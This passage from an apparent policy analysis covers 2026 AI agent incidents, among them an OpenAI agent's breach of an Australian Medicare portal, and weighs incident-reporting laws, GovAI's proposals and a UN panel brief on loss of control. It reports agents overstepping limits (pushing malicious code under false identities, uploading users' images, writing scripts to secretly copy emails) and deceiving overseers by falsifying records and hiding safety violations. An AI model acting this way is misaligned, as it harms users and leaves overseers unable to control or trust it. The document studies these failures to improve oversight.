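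The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found agents taking unauthorised actions in the real world during its tests. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* summarises the institute's report of 4 August. Agents took such actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%). One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the 8% rate does not apply to the products people normally use.

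OpenAI continued to find cases. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes six that the company disclosed in September, along with a new system for publishing them. Others since then include 53 in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports one that OpenAI revealed in November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

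The most politically awkward case was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not hear of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The victim of the July attack detected it within days, but the people responsible for the Medicare portal did not know about the breach for about three months, so they could not protect the system or tell the public.

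These disclosures suggest that companies can find some emerging risks in their existing logs once they know what to search for. Repeating such searches whenever another organisation reports a new kind of failure, not only after a disaster, would make sense. As with the incident databases, though, the number of disclosures partly depends on how hard people look.

Public records had contained little of this. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which covers only autonomous agents, has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, fewer than the image uploads OpenAI disclosed in one batch.

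On 16 October three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary guidance that calls such events "control incidents". It defines a control incident as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, when neither an operator nor an attacker directed it. This definition would at least have given the on-call staff of 27 June a category for what they were seeing.

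### What the law required

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the main differences:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Safety framework | Developer must publish one | Developer must publish one |
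| Other provisions | Protection for whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

New York's deadline is much shorter, but the definition of an incident matters more. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to falsify their records, but the attempts that succeeded were small tests.

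If both laws had applied and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the two investigations, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made a difference. A report on the compromised server, due 72 hours after 5 July, would have arrived by 8 July, three days before the attack. But the compromise was a near miss, and a law limited to critical incidents would presumably not have covered it.

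OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later did the same. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case may bring out internal records about the May and June warnings that METR's remit did not cover, but this will be slow, and OpenAI's lawyers will have good reason to keep the company's explanations short.

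### GovAI's proposals

GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. They can be tested against July:

| Proposal | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A regulator could have learned of the server compromise before the attack |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The law would clearly apply to a model that was never for sale |
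| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI would not have set the limits of the inquiry |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face could have called OpenAI straight away |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators would have had fewer gaps in the transcripts |
| Try out "safe harbour" protection for early, candid reports | Staff would have had less to fear from reporting a doubtful case |
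| Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share lessons | Other companies could have checked their own test environments sooner |

Tracing agents would probably have helped most in July, since Hugging Face had the evidence and lacked only the name of the agents' operator. The first proposal matters most for emerging risks but is also the hardest to put into practice.

One objection is that an agency could receive too many reports. If a developer ran 10,000 tests under the same conditions as the British institute and agents committed breaches equally often, it would have about 820 runs to report. A small agency could not read them all properly and might miss the serious ones. Lawmakers could ask for individual reports of significant breaches and monthly totals for the others, but somebody would still have to decide which breaches are significant.

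Companies may also become less candid, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned, and METR had the same worry about its own work. OpenAI admitted in August that some early signs could have led to a faster response, and anyone suing the company can quote that admission. Safe harbour protection is meant to deal with this, but if it is too generous it could shield a company from the consequences of negligence. A reasonable compromise would protect prompt reports of near misses and leave people who suffer harm free to sue.

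The third objection is cost, which matters to the current US administration. President Trump has rejected what he calls "overly burdensome regulation" in favour of a voluntary framework. However, GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies' own announcements, victims, independent researchers and government testers, even though several places already had reporting laws. Voluntary disclosure has produced much information, but mostly after the harm had occurred.

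No reporting rule would have been enough without better judgement inside OpenAI, because the staff who decided on 27 June that the test could continue would probably not have filed a near-miss report about it.

### The UN panel's brief

The broadest outside assessment came from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, about this incident.

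The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control much as the EU Code does. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, on the three conditions that researchers had warned about: a goal that conflicts with people's intentions, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in July. The panel's more immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they did so.

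The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, which is sensible when the evidence is one well-documented incident. It describes how fields such as aviation and nuclear power handle similar problems, but makes no recommendations, because the General Assembly asked the panel to inform policy without prescribing it.

The panel's 40 members came from an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed the candidates. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* lists the criteria as outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, so the panel has at least 20 nationalities. The secretary-general proposed the members, and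 the General Assembly appointed them in February for three-year terms. They serve as individuals, and the UN cannot review or veto their findings.

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* notes an objection to the panel's mandate. Wide membership should make the findings harder to dismiss as the view of one country or company. The published criteria, like those of other expert panels, leave out candidates' record of past judgements. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the two bodies are not fully independent.

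Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, question why the panel chose this incident first and criticise the panel's lack of transparency. They mainly object that the brief treats the attack primarily as a fault in the models. They see it as a failure of corporate oversight that existing ideas about liability could address.

The record gives them some support. OpenAI chose to run the test without its usual monitors and restarted it after a serious compromise. It later found that the settings and instructions used in ordinary ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But the brief does discuss these failures. In passages quoted by Common Dreams, it says the incident exposed weaknesses in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The models'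 behaviour matters too, since a company that fixes only its network is still at risk if later agents find another way out.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a much wider remit than METR but much less access. The panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's report and published research, so it could not determine what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* says that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel has this limitation too, because it sees only incidents that have been made public.
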